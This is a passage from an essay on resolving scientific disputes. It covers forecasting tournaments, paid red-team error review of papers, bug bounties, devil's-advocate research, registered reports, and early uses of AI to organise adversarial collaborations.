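These forecasts rested on different starting assumptions. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. Concerned participants gave such arguments more weight and noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for less intelligent ones. No question that can be answered by 2030 is likely to settle which of these assumptions is the better guide to 2100.

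In an earlier tournament run by much of the same team, four months of discussion also failed to bring the two sides together. In the abstract, Karger, Tetlock and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation, that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk that events will embarrass them. They support this by reporting that people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. This is suggestive, but those people may have believed that the danger lies further off, and sceptics run just as little risk of being embarrassed by their forecasts for 2100.

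Both groups in the 2023 study also said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. The researchers think this is probably because people trust their peers to have noticed something important, not because they want to fit in. Even so, a whole camp could keep its view because each member is waiting for the others to change theirs.

Most of the cruxes will have answers by 2030, and anyone can then check whether the participants revise their forecasts as far as they said they would. The answers will also show which side better predicted the near future. The researchers leave open how much this should count in favour of that side's forecast for 2100.

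## Paying critics to find errors: red-team review

Critics can find some mistakes in scientific papers without a rival theory or a new experiment. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a paper that helped to promote austerity in Europe. Three years later Thomas Herndon, a PhD student, tried to reproduce its results for a class assignment and found that a key spreadsheet calculation covered only 15 of the 20 countries it was meant to include. Reinhart and Rogoff supplied their data and admitted this and two other errors, but they maintain that their overall conclusion is sound.

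The psychologist Malte Elson uses this case in *Cash for catching scientific errors* (Nature, 2024) to argue that scientists rely too much on luck to find errors. Herndon needed the authors' spreadsheet and a reason to open it, and the organiser of a red-team review gives critics both.

### How a review works

An organiser can bring in critics during planning, once the data and code are ready, when the manuscript is finished, or after publication. Lakens and Tiokhin would like to hire different critics for each stage, according to their skills.

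Next, the organiser has to choose a team that includes both subject experts and programmers. A subject expert may never look at the code, and a good programmer may not know whether a questionnaire measures what it should. Ian Hussey, who runs the University of Bern's ERROR programme with Elson and Ruben Arslan, says a reviewer may need more technical knowledge than the authors, because the reviewer has to know which kinds of error are likely.

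The critics then need the materials, data and code, which journal reviewers often work without. Jan Wessel, a neuroscientist who has been through both kinds of review, told The Transmitter in *Bounty hunting for blunders* that peer review is like having someone comment on your outfit in the street, while an error review is like having them comment when you wake up naked. If the work is unpublished, the critics may have to sign a confidentiality agreement before they see the materials.

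Organisers can pay critics for their time, for each fault they find, or for both. Lakens and Tiokhin decided against offering co-authorship, because a critic who wants to be a co-author has a reason to hold back criticism that could stop the paper's publication. Someone also has to rate how serious each fault is. If money depends on the rating, an arbiter should do it rather than the critic or the authors.

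Finally, the authors answer the reports, and the organiser usually publishes their answers with the criticisms. ERROR also asks authors to acknowledge the errors whenever they discuss the paper in future. If the errors are moderate or major, it recommends that they seek a correction, though it can't force a journal to print one.

### The Red Team Challenge

Lakens and Tiokhin tried the procedure in 2020 on a manuscript that Nicholas Coles and three co-authors were ready to submit to a journal. They chose a finished manuscript because joining a study from the start would have taken as long as the study itself, and nobody yet knew whether any critics would want the job. They called for critics on social media and Lakens's blog, and 22 people expressed interest. They picked five at random, one for each area: the psychology of emotion, research design, statistics, computational reproducibility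 (whether the code produces the reported numbers), and a "wildcard" for other skills.

Each critic received $200 and had three weeks. Arslan served as arbiter. He wrote in *Get your research project reviewed by The Red Team*, a 2020 post on Andrew Gelman's blog, that the colleague who asked him had picked him partly because he had been sceptical of that colleague's research plans at a conference. This is a good reason when authors choose their own arbiter, because a favourable ruling from a friend would be less convincing.

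The critics submitted 107 reports. Arslan found 18 separate critical issues among them, but classed only five as major. Two of the major issues were previously unknown limitations of a key manipulation (what the experimenters changed to see its effect). The other three were an inadequate power analysis (the calculation of how many participants a study needs), a wrongly reported statistical test in the supplement, and missing information about the sample.

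The original call promised to donate $100 to charity for every critical problem, up to $2,000. Arslan ultimately awarded $100 for each major issue, $20 for minor problems with reproducing the results, and $10 for other minor issues that were easy to fix. The donations came to $660, whereas the 18 issues would have raised $1,800 at the advertised rate. Critics who relied on the bounty for income might have minded the difference, but nobody seems to have minded here, as the money went to charity.

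Including the stipends, the review cost $1,660, or about $16 per report, $92 per critical issue and $332 per major error. These figures exclude the work of Arslan, who judged the reports, and of the authors, who had to respond to them.

Coles and his co-authors decided not to submit the manuscript and began a new study to address some of the problems. Their decision is better evidence that the review was useful than the number of reports is, because authors don't usually postpone a finished paper over minor problems.

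Lakens and Tiokhin concluded from the trial only that "it can be done". Nobody gave the same manuscript to ordinary reviewers, who might have noticed the weak power analysis for free. So the trial can't show whether the payment, the access to code or the number of critics accounted for the errors found. The number of errors the critics missed is also unknown, though an organiser could measure this by planting errors in a manuscript and counting how many the critics find. The authors had also volunteered, and Coles readily admitted faults. Less willing authors might have disputed all 107 reports.

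### The Red Team Market

After the trial, the organisers set up a company, Red Team Market, to sell reviews in the social sciences. According to ASAPbio's *Red Team Market*, an entry in a directory of review services, clients explained what they wanted checked and how much they could spend. The company found critics, who signed a contract and assessed a research plan, manuscript or published paper. The company then checked their comments for professionalism and compiled a report. It also began to offer analyses of suspected fraud.

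The company hoped to attract researchers, who could pay out of a grant, and governments, which might hire critics before basing an expensive policy on a study. Tiokhin told Hobma and Gaillard, in *JOTE in Conversation*, that journals could also audit a random sample of their papers. He suspected that even infrequent audits would make authors more careful. The idea is attractive because audits could improve papers that no critic reads, but the company closed before anyone could test it.

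Tiokhin left academia for a consulting job in 2022, and nobody else could take over. The company had found willing critics and made a small profit from a few paying clients, but there was too little demand to employ anyone, even part-time.

### ERROR at the University of Bern

ERROR began in February 2024 and doesn't depend on clients. The University of Bern has given it 250,000 Swiss francs (about $289,000) to run until January 2028. The team selects influential papers, mostly in psychology, asks the authors for permission and finds a reviewer for each paper.

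Pesquisa FAPESP's *Cash reward for finding errors in influential articles* reports that a reviewer who finds no errors still receives at least $285. According to Nature, reviewers can earn up to 1,000 francs for checking a paper and up to 2,500 francs in bonuses, with the largest bonuses for errors that lead to a major correction or a retraction. Authors receive 250 francs for answering questions and sharing their data, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none. The team plans 100 reviews and its budget averages 2,500 francs per paper, so it couldn't pay the largest bonuses for many of them.

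The team has found it much harder to get permission than to find errors. By August 2024 it had selected 134 papers but had permission to review only 17. Most of the other authors hadn't replied. Some said that the data no longer existed or that they couldn't legally share them. Elson doesn't press authors who give legal reasons, even though technical workarounds often exist.

In July 2025 Elson reported in *The ERROR project*, another post on Gelman's blog, that the team had published four complete reviews. It would have to publish about three a month from then on to reach 100 by January 2028. At least six are now public, and Hussey was due to present the programme in September 2026, according to Peer Community In's *PCI Webinar Series*.

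The most serious finding so far concerns a 2018 paper by Hehman and colleagues. It linked disproportionate police killing of Black people in regions of the United States to the implicit racial prejudice of white residents, as measured by a test that times how quickly people sort words and pictures. *Error report for: Hehman et al. (2018)* explains that the statistical model did not properly adjust for the share of Black people in each region's population. With a better adjustment, the link with prejudice was no longer significant, but there was still a link with another measure, the stereotype that associates Black people with weapons. ERROR classed the problem as a major error and recommended a correction.

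The reviewer of a paper on well-being during the COVID-19 pandemic found several moderate errors. Researchers who run many statistical tests will get some positive results by chance, so they often apply a correction that makes each test stricter. According to *Error report for Lades et al. (2020)*, the paper suggested that the authors had done this throughout, but they had corrected only the results in the supplement. Of the 42 significant results in the article itself, 11 would not have been significant after the correction. The main conclusions still stood, but a reader who relied on one of those 11 results would have been misled.

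Other reviews turned up little that mattered. *Error report for Joel et al. (2017)* lists small slips in a paper on romantic attraction, such as giving the number of predictors as 38 instead of 40. The reviewer also thought some analyses made the model look better than it was, but this did no harm because the authors had also tested the model on a separate group of people. For another paper, the reviewer had to repair the code before it would run. *Error report for Cikara et al. (2014)* credits the reviewer and the author with making working code public, which will help anyone who later doubts the paper.

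The first four reviews found one major error, but we can't use these papers to estimate how common such errors are. Authors who kept their data in order and were willing to let a stranger look at them are probably more careful than most. If so, ERROR will tend to underestimate the frequency of major errors, and more reviews won't fix that as long as authors can decline.

### Paying for time or for faults

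Arslan had offered to pay strangers for finding errors in his own work before he judged Coles's. His *Bug Bounty Program* offers €10 for a coding error that changes a number in a supplement, €50 for one that changes a number in the paper but no conclusion, and €400 for one that changes the main conclusion in the abstract. He pays more for errors in preprints than in published papers because he would rather hear about them while they are easy to correct.

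| | Pay for looking | Pay for finding faults | Who rates the faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Team Challenge | $200 per critic | $10 to $100 per critical issue, to charity | An outside arbiter |
| Arslan's bounty | None | From a beer to €400 | Arslan |
| ERROR | At least $285 | Up to 2,500 francs | The ERROR team |

A pure bounty costs nothing if the paper has no errors. But Arslan received only small submissions, and he noted that he probably hears only from people who find something. If nobody writes, either the paper is sound or nobody has read the code. An organiser who pays critics for their time at least knows how many people checked the paper.

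Paying critics for each fault also gives both sides a reason to haggle over what counts as a fault. Arslan thinks leaving out a citation can be quite serious, but he offers only a beer for it because people can argue endlessly about which citations a paper needs. This avoids quarrels, but it directs critics towards errors that are easy to prove. A misleading theoretical argument may do more damage than a coding error, but it would be very hard to decide how much to pay for finding one.

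Software projects have more experience with bounties, and not all of it is encouraging. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended its bounty on 1 February 2026 because so many people were sending in junk reports, many of them written by AI. He reports in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that since March the project has received more reports than before, and better ones, so people evidently kept looking for faults without the bounty. AI tools were also getting better at finding real bugs, so ending the bounty may not be the only reason for the improvement.

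The critics in the Red Team Challenge told the organisers that the charity donations hadn't motivated them much. They were happy to find errors for decent pay. A flat fee, perhaps with a modest bonus for major faults, therefore seems better for reviewing a scientific paper.

The fee has to be high enough to attract senior critics. One reader of Gelman's blog warned that $200 might put off senior academics, who would review a paper for free out of duty but would compare any fee with their consulting rates. The work may then fall to junior people. ERROR's reviewers are often doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers, who could hurt their careers by embarrassing someone established. Tiago Lubiana, the wildcard critic in the Red Team Challenge, didn't have this worry because he was a doctoral student in bioinformatics reviewing a psychology paper, but he also knew that the details of the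 psychology were beyond him.

### Friendly and hostile critics

ERROR's first review was friendly. Wessel, whose paper was reviewed, had gone to college with Elson. They discussed which paper to use, and Wessel wanted one he had written alone so that no former student would suffer if it turned out to be wrong. The reviewer, Russell Poldrack, worked on similar questions and found the job more fun than ordinary peer review.

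Poldrack checked a tenth of the studies in the paper's literature review and found a few wrongly copied values. Wessel then had his trainees recheck all the studies, and they found more mistakes but also made some new ones. A hostile critic would probably not have got this much help. Wessel even ran a simulation, from which he estimated a 96% chance that his dataset still contained at least one error.

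Hostile critics look for errors without being paid. Arslan once put up an anonymous form for reporting errors in his work and received one submission. He learned of more errors by "stepping on people's toes", though he doesn't recommend this as a system. People who dislike a conclusion will keep looking after a friendly critic has stopped. But they may also call a defensible choice an error, so they need an arbiter more than friendly critics do.

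### Real dissent and devil's advocates

An organiser who can't find a real opponent might pay someone to play one. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has studied whether this works. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants considered how much compensation to award in a case. Each participant learned that two others shared her view that it should be low. In some groups, a fourth person argued for high compensation. Participants believed either that this was the person's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate. The arguments were identical and programmed in advance, so any difference between these two conditions had to come from what participants believed about the dissenter.

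Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a devil's advocate mainly thought of further reasons for their original view. A follow-up study, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), varied what the group knew about the advocate's real opinion. Some groups didn't know it, some knew that the advocate agreed with them, and some knew that the advocate believed the assigned position. This time the researchers measured the number and quality of people's solutions. Groups with an authentic dissenter did better than all three kinds of group with a devil's advocate.

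Surprisingly, the advocate who really believed the position did worse than the ordinary dissenter, even though both held the same view. Perhaps people stop listening once they know someone has been told to disagree. Nemeth suggests in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that nobody can properly argue with a person who is pretending.

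Assigned dissent can still be useful. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro had 25 groups work on a complicated planning task. Some used a devil's advocate, who attacks the plan, and others used dialectical inquiry, in which someone defends a rival plan based on opposite assumptions. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer. Neither method involved real dissent, so the result doesn't contradict Nemeth, but it does suggest that an assigned critic's instructions matter.

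Nemeth's results apply to only part of what hired critics do. A spreadsheet that leaves out five countries is wrong whatever the critic believes, and the authors can check it themselves. Someone who reports such an error for money isn't pretending, either. Sincerity matters more when the critic argues that a measure is misguided or that the results have a better explanation, because the authors then have to be willing to reconsider. For that kind of criticism, organisers should look for someone who already doubts the paper and pay them for their time, instead of assigning doubts to a neutral person.

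### How red-team reviews fail

Paid critics can overwhelm authors with trivial findings. Of the 107 reports in the Red Team Challenge, at most 18 raised a separate issue that Arslan considered critical. Lubiana (2020) explains why in *The Red Team Challenge (Part 4)*. He thought the manuscript excellent and the code better than most he had seen in biology, but "I was being paid to review it, so I had to find something". Most of his 11 reports suggested ways to tidy the code, though Arslan classed one as major. The organiser could reduce this pressure by telling critics that "no errors found" is an acceptable report and asking them to list what they checked.

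Critics may also share the authors' assumptions. The Red Team Challenge recruited through social media and a blog about research methods, so its volunteers were probably good at spotting the faults that such blogs discuss. Adding similar critics helps less than it seems to, because they tend to miss the same things. This problem of correlated error also affects AI reviewers. Lubiana's wildcard place was a sensible precaution, but an outsider who doesn't know a field's assumptions may not know which to question.

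Authors who choose their own critics are tempted to pick lenient ones. When the editors of the *Journal of Neurochemistry* examined more than 1,000 submissions, they found that reviewers suggested by the authors were 2.4 times as likely to recommend acceptance as other reviewers. The journal stopped accepting suggestions. ERROR doesn't let authors nominate their papers or their reviewers, and the Red Team Challenge drew its critics at random. Red Team Market was more vulnerable to bias because the client who wanted a favorable report often paid for it, and could keep an unfavorable one private. A client who wants to discredit someone else's work is tempted to pick hostile critics, as when officials appoint loyal critics to attack an unwelcome finding.

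Checking one paper at a time won't reveal faults that run through a whole literature. Wessel's paper described one such fault. Psychologists often study self-control with a task in which people press a button when they see one signal and hold back when they see another. Wessel showed that the task measures holding back only if the signal to hold back is fairly rare and the signals come in quick succession. Otherwise people may have no urge to suppress. About 40% of the studies he reviewed had used unsuitable settings. A critic hired to check one of those studies could have rerun the code, reproduced every number and found no errors.

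## Accepting a study before its results are known: registered reports

In a registered report, reviewers see the plan before the study begins, and the journal accepts the study before anyone knows the result. The psychologists who ran self-control experiments with unsuitable settings could easily have chosen better ones if a reviewer had seen their plans first.

In 2013, *Cortex*, a journal of neuroscience and psychology, was among the first to offer registered reports. *Improving research on developmental psychopathology with Registered Reports* (Syed and Frankenhuis, 2025) reports that more than 300 journals now offer the format, most of them in psychology.

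### The first stage

The first submission contains the introduction, the method and the planned analysis. The authors explain why the question matters, state hypotheses precise enough to be proven wrong and justify the number of participants. In a good plan, they also state what they will conclude from each possible outcome.

Reviewers may recommend rejection because the question isn't worth asking, the hypotheses don't follow from the theory, or the method couldn't answer the question. They may also want a larger sample. Journals require different levels of statistical power, which is the chance that a study will detect an effect that exists. Baldwin (2023), in *Misaligned incentives in mental health research*, gives examples ranging from no minimum to 95%. A high minimum keeps out weak tests, but also people who study rare conditions or can't afford many participants.

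Baldwin reports that reviewers at *Cortex* rejected 10% of registered reports at the first stage and none at the second, while the journal rejected about 90% of ordinary articles. Researchers willing to write a detailed plan may have better studies to begin with, so switching format wouldn't necessarily improve a given study's chances of acceptance that much. Syed and Frankenhuis point out that studies of existing data are riskier to submit because nobody can go back and measure something the original researchers left out.

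### What can still sink the paper

At the second stage, reviewers can object if the authors carried out the plan badly, didn't explain departures from it or drew conclusions that the evidence doesn't support. They can't object that the hypothesis was uninteresting or the design unsound. The authors may add analyses they thought of later if they label them as exploratory, but they can't fill the abstract with those and leave out the planned ones.

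The journal can withdraw its in-principle acceptance if the authors change the study in a way the editor won't approve. Syed and Frankenhuis advise authors to contact the editor as soon as they expect a change. They have found editors sympathetic, but know of no research on this. Baldwin once lost access to a dataset after receiving in-principle acceptance. She found a similar one and wrote a new plan for it, which reviewers approved. If the editor withdraws the acceptance, the authors can still run the study and submit it as an ordinary article, but its publication can then depend on the results.

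Laboratory work can go wrong in more ways. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers, using registered reports. Many of the papers left out essential details and some of the original authors didn't help, so the team published plans for only 87 experiments. Once work began, 67% of the reviewed protocols needed changes, and the team could make only 41% of those changes. It completed 50 experiments. The other 37 never produced a result, even though their plans had been approved and a journal had committed to publishing them.

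### Levels of bias control

Some researchers get their plans reviewed through a service called Peer Community in Registered Reports instead of a journal. Other researchers review the plans and finished articles, which are posted online, and an editor, called a recommender, grants in-principle acceptance. The authors can later choose among participating journals, which accept the service's reviews.

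Each acceptance comes with a level of bias control, which records how much the authors could already know about the data. At Level 6, the strictest, none of the data exist yet and the authors won't generate any until they have in-principle acceptance. At Level 3, the authors have already received at least some of the data, for example by downloading them, but certify that they haven't looked at any part.

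One Level 6 study is a good example of dissent. Hundreds of papers describe nanoparticles that are supposed to detect substances in the main fluid of a living cell. But nanoparticles generally enter cells inside small sealed compartments, and reportedly only 1 or 2% escape. Maha Said, Raphaël Lévy and two colleagues therefore planned to repeat an influential 2012 experiment with a copper sensor to check where the particles end up. Their plan received in-principle acceptance in July 2024, after two rounds of review. If the particles are stuck in the compartments, the team won't have to persuade an editor to publish a result so unwelcome to the field.

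In the same month, a team received Level 3 acceptance for a meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier studies on anxiety and how people learn and unlearn fear. The team had already obtained some of the data, so readers have to trust that they hadn't looked at it. Baldwin suggests that researchers who know a dataset well use a stricter statistical threshold or show how the result changes under many reasonable analyses. Some journals won't accept data that the researchers have already accessed.

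### How a journal can hide the evidence for a dissenter

Suppose researchers run 100 studies, each testing a different hypothesis, and 40 of the hypotheses are true. Each study has 80% power and a 5% chance of finding an effect when there is none.

| | Studies | Positive results | Negative results | Negative results printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect is real | 40 | 32 | 8 | Fewer than 1 |
| No effect | 60 | 3 | 57 | About 3 |
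| Total | 100 | 35 | 65 | About 3 |

Of the 100 studies, 35 find a positive result. The journal prints all of these but only one in twenty of the negative results, so about 91% of its articles report success. It prints about three of the 57 studies that correctly found no effect. If it had accepted all 100 studies in advance, it would have printed all 57.

Real journals have looked much like this. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* (Ellis, 2022) cites a survey of 2,434 papers in 20 fields. In psychology and psychiatry, 91.5% of papers reported support for the hypothesis they tested, the highest share of any field. Other combinations of true hypotheses, statistical power and editorial preference could produce the same figure, so the match doesn't mean that psychology journals publish exactly one of every twenty negative results.

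Most of the positive results in the example are correct (32 out of 35), so a reader who believed all of them would be wrong about only three. Someone who doubts one of those three is worse off. Suppose twenty teams test the same false hypothesis. On average, one team finds an effect and nineteen don't, and the journal prints the one positive result and about one of the nulls. The published evidence looks evenly split when the full evidence is nineteen to one against. A sceptic who pays for another study and finds nothing has a 5% chance of getting it printed. With a registered report, the sceptic knows before spending the money that the journal will print the study.

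The filter also tempts researchers to try one analysis after another until one comes out positive, a practice known as p-hacking. If this raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 20%, the 60 false hypotheses would produce 12 positive results instead of 3, and more than a quarter of all positive results would be wrong. Researchers have less reason to do this in a registered report, because a positive result doesn't improve their chances of publication, and reviewers compare the final analysis with the plan.

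### How registered reports compare with ordinary papers

Registered reports contain many more negative results than ordinary papers, as they should if they remove the filter. In 2021, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Syed and Frankenhuis note that the gap was similar for original studies and replications, so it didn't arise just because people use registered reports to repeat doubtful findings.

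Other writers sometimes misquote these figures. Baldwin, for example, at one point attributes the 44% figure to preregistered studies rather than registered reports. The distinction matters because preregistration alone has a much weaker record. Pick, Takola and colleagues, in *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*, find mixed evidence that it reduces p-hacking and similar practices. Preregistered plans are often vague, and researchers often depart from them without saying so.

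The 96% success rate in ordinary papers is suspicious even without a comparison. If every hypothesis had been true and every study had 80% power, only about 80% of the studies should have succeeded. So either the studies had extremely high power and almost all tested true hypotheses, or something had filtered the results.

Syed and Frankenhuis also mention a 2025 comparison that excluded replications and found a smaller gap, with 63% of results significant in registered reports and 86% in ordinary papers. They don't trust it much, because its coders recorded only 89% of the registered reports as preregistered, when by definition all of them are. The objection is fair, but the size of the gap still seems less certain than its direction.

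A low success rate could also mean that registered reports are poor experiments that miss real effects. Courtney Soderberg and colleagues had 353 researchers rate 29 registered reports and 57 comparison papers. Half of the comparison papers came from the same lead authors, and the other half covered similar topics in the same journals at about the same time. In the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021), each researcher rated one registered report and one matched paper, in random order. They first rated the introduction and method on 8 criteria, before they saw whether the study had "worked", then the results and discussion on 7 more, and finally the title and abstract on 4.

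Registered reports did better on average on all 19 criteria. The difference was substantial for the rigour of the methods and analysis and for overall quality. It was slight for the novelty of the question and for whether the findings would inspire new research, and ordinary papers might actually be slightly better on those criteria. Some of the researchers, including Soderberg, have worked for the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes registered reports. But Baldwin reports that the results held even among raters who had doubted that the format improves quality, so enthusiasm for it probably doesn't explain them.

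*Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O'Mahony, 2023), a doctoral thesis, matched each of 170 registered reports in psychology, health and related fields with two ordinary papers. The registered reports again supported fewer hypotheses. They also came with shared data and materials more often, and some of their methods were more rigorous. In a much smaller sample of 12 papers of each type, O'Mahony looked for signs that authors had invented a hypothesis after seeing the results and presented it as a prediction. She found some in the ordinary papers and none in the registered reports, but thinks this needs replication.

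She also found that papers with more positive findings received more citations, among both registered reports and ordinary papers. By agreeing in advance to publish a study, a journal can get a dissenting result into print, but other researchers may still ignore that result.

### Why this doesn't prove that the format works

The researchers chose to write registered reports rather than being assigned to. Those with risky hypotheses have the most to gain from guaranteed publication, so registered reports may contain more hypotheses that were likely to fail. Researchers who choose the format may also be unusually careful. Soderberg and colleagues partly accounted for that carefulness by including other papers from the same lead authors, but even a careful researcher may reserve the format for their best-designed project.

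Careful researchers presumably choose to preregister too, so if carefulness were the whole reason registered reports look better, preregistered studies should look better as well. Yet the only study Pick and colleagues cite that looked at preregistration alone found no evidence that it reduced p-hacking or invented predictions. This makes it more likely that the journal's promise and the second-stage check explain part of the difference, though it doesn't rule out the explanation about risky hypotheses.

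A randomised trial could separate these explanations. Nosek et al. (2022) proposed one in *NSF Science of Science Proposal*. HigherGov's grant database entry, *Randomized Control Trial of the Registered Reports Publishing Format*, lists $750,000 from the US National Science Foundation for September 2022 to August 2026. The money has supported two trials, whose results appear to be unpublished as of late 2026.

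The first study uses the Global Flourishing Study, a five-year survey of about 240,000 people in 22 countries. Researchers who want the data early must submit a plan, and Center for Open Science's *Measuring the Impact of Registered Reports* invites them to be randomly assigned to write either a preregistration or a registered report. This should be a good test of what a journal's advance acceptance adds to a public plan. But participants may abandon their assigned format, which could weaken the comparison. Everyone also analyses the same survey, so the results may not apply to laboratory experiments.

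The second trial tests only part of the format, so it can't show what happens when reviewers see a whole study before it starts. *Assessing the effects of a precommitment policy applied during peer review* (Haber, Errington and colleagues, 2024) introduces a policy called Registered Revisions, which applies when reviewers of an ordinary manuscript ask for new data or analyses. Under the policy, the authors write a plan for the extra work, and if the editor approves it, the journal accepts the paper before they do the work. Other manuscripts go through review as usual. According to the Center for Open Science's *The Registered Revisions Project*, seven journals in a pilot had randomised 24 manuscripts by the end of May 2025, and 5 of these had received a final decision. The organisers then began recruiting more journals. The main outcome is how long a decision takes, but they also count null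 results.

### Delay, exploration and unwelcome questions

First-stage review usually takes several months, which is hard on anyone with a short contract or a grant that is running out. Peer Community in Registered Reports offers a scheduled track to shorten the wait. Authors submit a short outline, and while they write the full plan, the recommender books reviewers for a fixed date several weeks later. Syed and Frankenhuis argue that registered reports may save time overall, because authors don't have to take a finished paper from journal to journal, but they admit there are no good data on this.

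The format suits exploratory research poorly. A researcher looking through data for patterns, or whose next experiment depends on the results of the last one, has no fixed plan to submit. Syed and Frankenhuis accept this but add that many researchers who call their work exploratory have expectations they could have stated as hypotheses.

The most serious limit for dissenters is that reviewers judge the question itself. They can no longer reject a study for its result, but they can call the question silly or already settled. They can also ask for a measure that favours the accepted view, perhaps one they developed themselves. Syed and Frankenhuis acknowledge that journals may be biased in the projects they accept, but think the format reduces such problems overall and that reviewers are more helpful when they can still improve a study. That may be true for most authors, but reviewers offended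 by a dissenter's question can now reject the study before it produces any data that might embarrass those reviewers.

Reviewers can still reject a registered report because they think its question isn't worth investigating. Parapsychologists had reason to worry about this, and one of their journals used an early version of the format. The *European Journal of Parapsychology* accepted studies in advance from 1976 to 1992, decades before mainstream psychology journals did. Its reviewers presumably thought psychic powers were worth investigating, but many psychologists would have disagreed. Journals can partly remedy the problem by giving up some of their discretion. *Royal Society Open Science* commits to publishing sound replications of studies it has published, whether or not reviewers find them important. This helps someone who doubts a particular finding, but not someone with a new theory.

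### Certifying that nobody has looked

When the data already exist, a registered report depends on the authors not having seen them. Baldwin says authors can prove this with a letter from the organisation that holds the data or certify it themselves. Dishonest authors could always look first, but it used to take some effort. An AI system can now run hundreds of analyses on a downloaded file in minutes, find a striking result and draft a plan that "predicts" it, and reviewers would see only a sensible plan.

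Honest authors can also submit predictions that aren't blind to the data. An author who has never opened the data file might ask an AI system which hypotheses to test, and the system may have been trained on published papers that used the same data. The author's certificate would still be true. Authors could at least disclose which AI systems helped with the plan and whether those systems had access to the data.

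Preventing researchers from seeing the data early is safer than trusting their certificates that they haven't looked. The Global Flourishing Study withholds each new wave of data from the public for a year, so a researcher who wants it sooner has to submit a plan first. Level 6, where the data don't exist yet, is safer still. But collecting new data costs money, and a challenger may have only the public dataset on which the accepted conclusion rests. If journals stopped trusting certificates altogether, they would exclude some of the people who most need registered reports.

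### Running an adversarial collaboration as a registered report

Adversaries who agree on a test still have to get it published. If reviewers demand major revisions after the study is finished, the two sides have to renegotiate it, which is especially hard for opponents. In a registered report, reviewers make those demands at the first stage, when both sides can still change the design and neither knows whom a change will help.

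Outside reviewers can also notice problems the adversaries missed. Two camps may agree on a test because it threatens neither of their theories, or they may share an assumption that someone from a third camp would question. Paid critics could also catch these problems, but they can't promise publication. The Cogitate researchers published a reviewed protocol in *PLOS ONE*, but this didn't oblige *Nature* to publish the results.

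The plan can record what each side will conclude from each outcome, so that the second-stage reviewers can check both sides' discussions against it. If one side blames the instrument for a failed prediction, the reviewers can require it to say that it came up with this explanation after seeing the results.

In-principle acceptance binds the journal but doesn't stop an adversary from withdrawing, so the arbiter still needs the right to publish with the remaining side. First-stage review also adds months to a project whose members may struggle to work together.

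## Using AI to organise, run and check a scientific dispute

Much of the work in an adversarial collaboration is dull. Someone has to read both sides' papers, list their disagreements, draft study designs that the other side might accept, and record who predicted what. Researchers have begun to use AI systems for parts of this work and for tasks that take more judgement, such as defending a theory or finding errors in a finished paper.

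### Extracting the claims and drafting experiments

In 2022 Rasha Kardosh, Asael Sklar and others reported that people who look at a display of faces overestimate how many belong to a minority. Kardosh and Sklar attribute this to salience in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation* (2026). Rare things attract attention and stick in the memory, so people think they have seen more of them than they have. When 45% of the faces in a display were Black, the average estimate was above 50%. When a group made up 25% of the display, participants overestimated its share more if the group was Black than if it was White.

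In that last comparison, White people were a minority on the screen but not in society, so being a minority in society seemed to have an effect beyond that of being rare on the screen. Surya Gayet and colleagues disputed the finding in *PNAS*, which had published it. In *Reply to Gayet et al*, Kardosh, Sklar and Hassin (2022) defended minority salience as both a social and a cognitive phenomenon.

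The two camps later agreed to an adversarial collaboration with Barbara Mellers, who had been the arbiter between Kahneman and Hertwig. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues published the result in June 2026 as *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*. They used large language models to extract and organise the competing claims in the debate, which helped to identify the central disagreements. The models also generated the first experimental designs, which people then refined into two preregistered experiments. These varied the ethnicity of both the minority faces and the participants' communities.

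Varying both makes this a good test. If every participant lives where Black people are a minority, a stronger effect for Black faces could come from Black people's place in that society or from something about the photographs used. Researchers can separate the two explanations by showing the same faces to people who live where Black people are the majority.

Participants again overestimated the share of minority faces, and did so more when the minority on the screen was also a minority in their own community. The two camps' confidence in the key hypotheses converged after they saw the results. Isch and colleagues had no before-and-after record of confidence for the projects they surveyed.

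The project does not show that AI caused the convergence, though. Mellers and colleagues point out that they did not compare their project with an adversarial collaboration run without AI, or with any other way of settling a dispute. They had an experienced arbiter, two willing camps and a narrow question that an experiment could answer, which might have been enough without AI. To find out what AI adds, someone would have to randomly assign AI help to half of a few dozen disputes, then count how many in each group reach a joint article and how long they take.

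An agreement between these two camps also leaves out a third. A team led by Brian Guay attributes minority overestimation to uncertainty, which leads people to shift their answers towards the group sizes they expect. Kardosh and Sklar accept that this happens too, but argue that it can't push an estimate from 45% to above 50% if people expect minorities to be smaller than half.

Mellers and colleagues suggest that an AI tool can also act as an impartial observer and make the process seem fairer. That could help two camps who don't trust each other to get started. But the process may not actually be fairer, because a model's summary might favour the camp that has published more or written more clearly. It may also miss things that never got into print, such as the remark about mental effort that Robert Logie made in a lecture. The obvious safeguard is to have each camp correct the summary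 of its own position before anyone designs a study.

The designs need checking as well. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, warns that an agent may change a method, a dataset and a setting at once, then credit the improvement to the method. The agent has then observed a difference without testing its hypothesis. An opponent would probably notice this quickly, which is one reason to keep people involved in the design stage.

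### Letting AI represent a side

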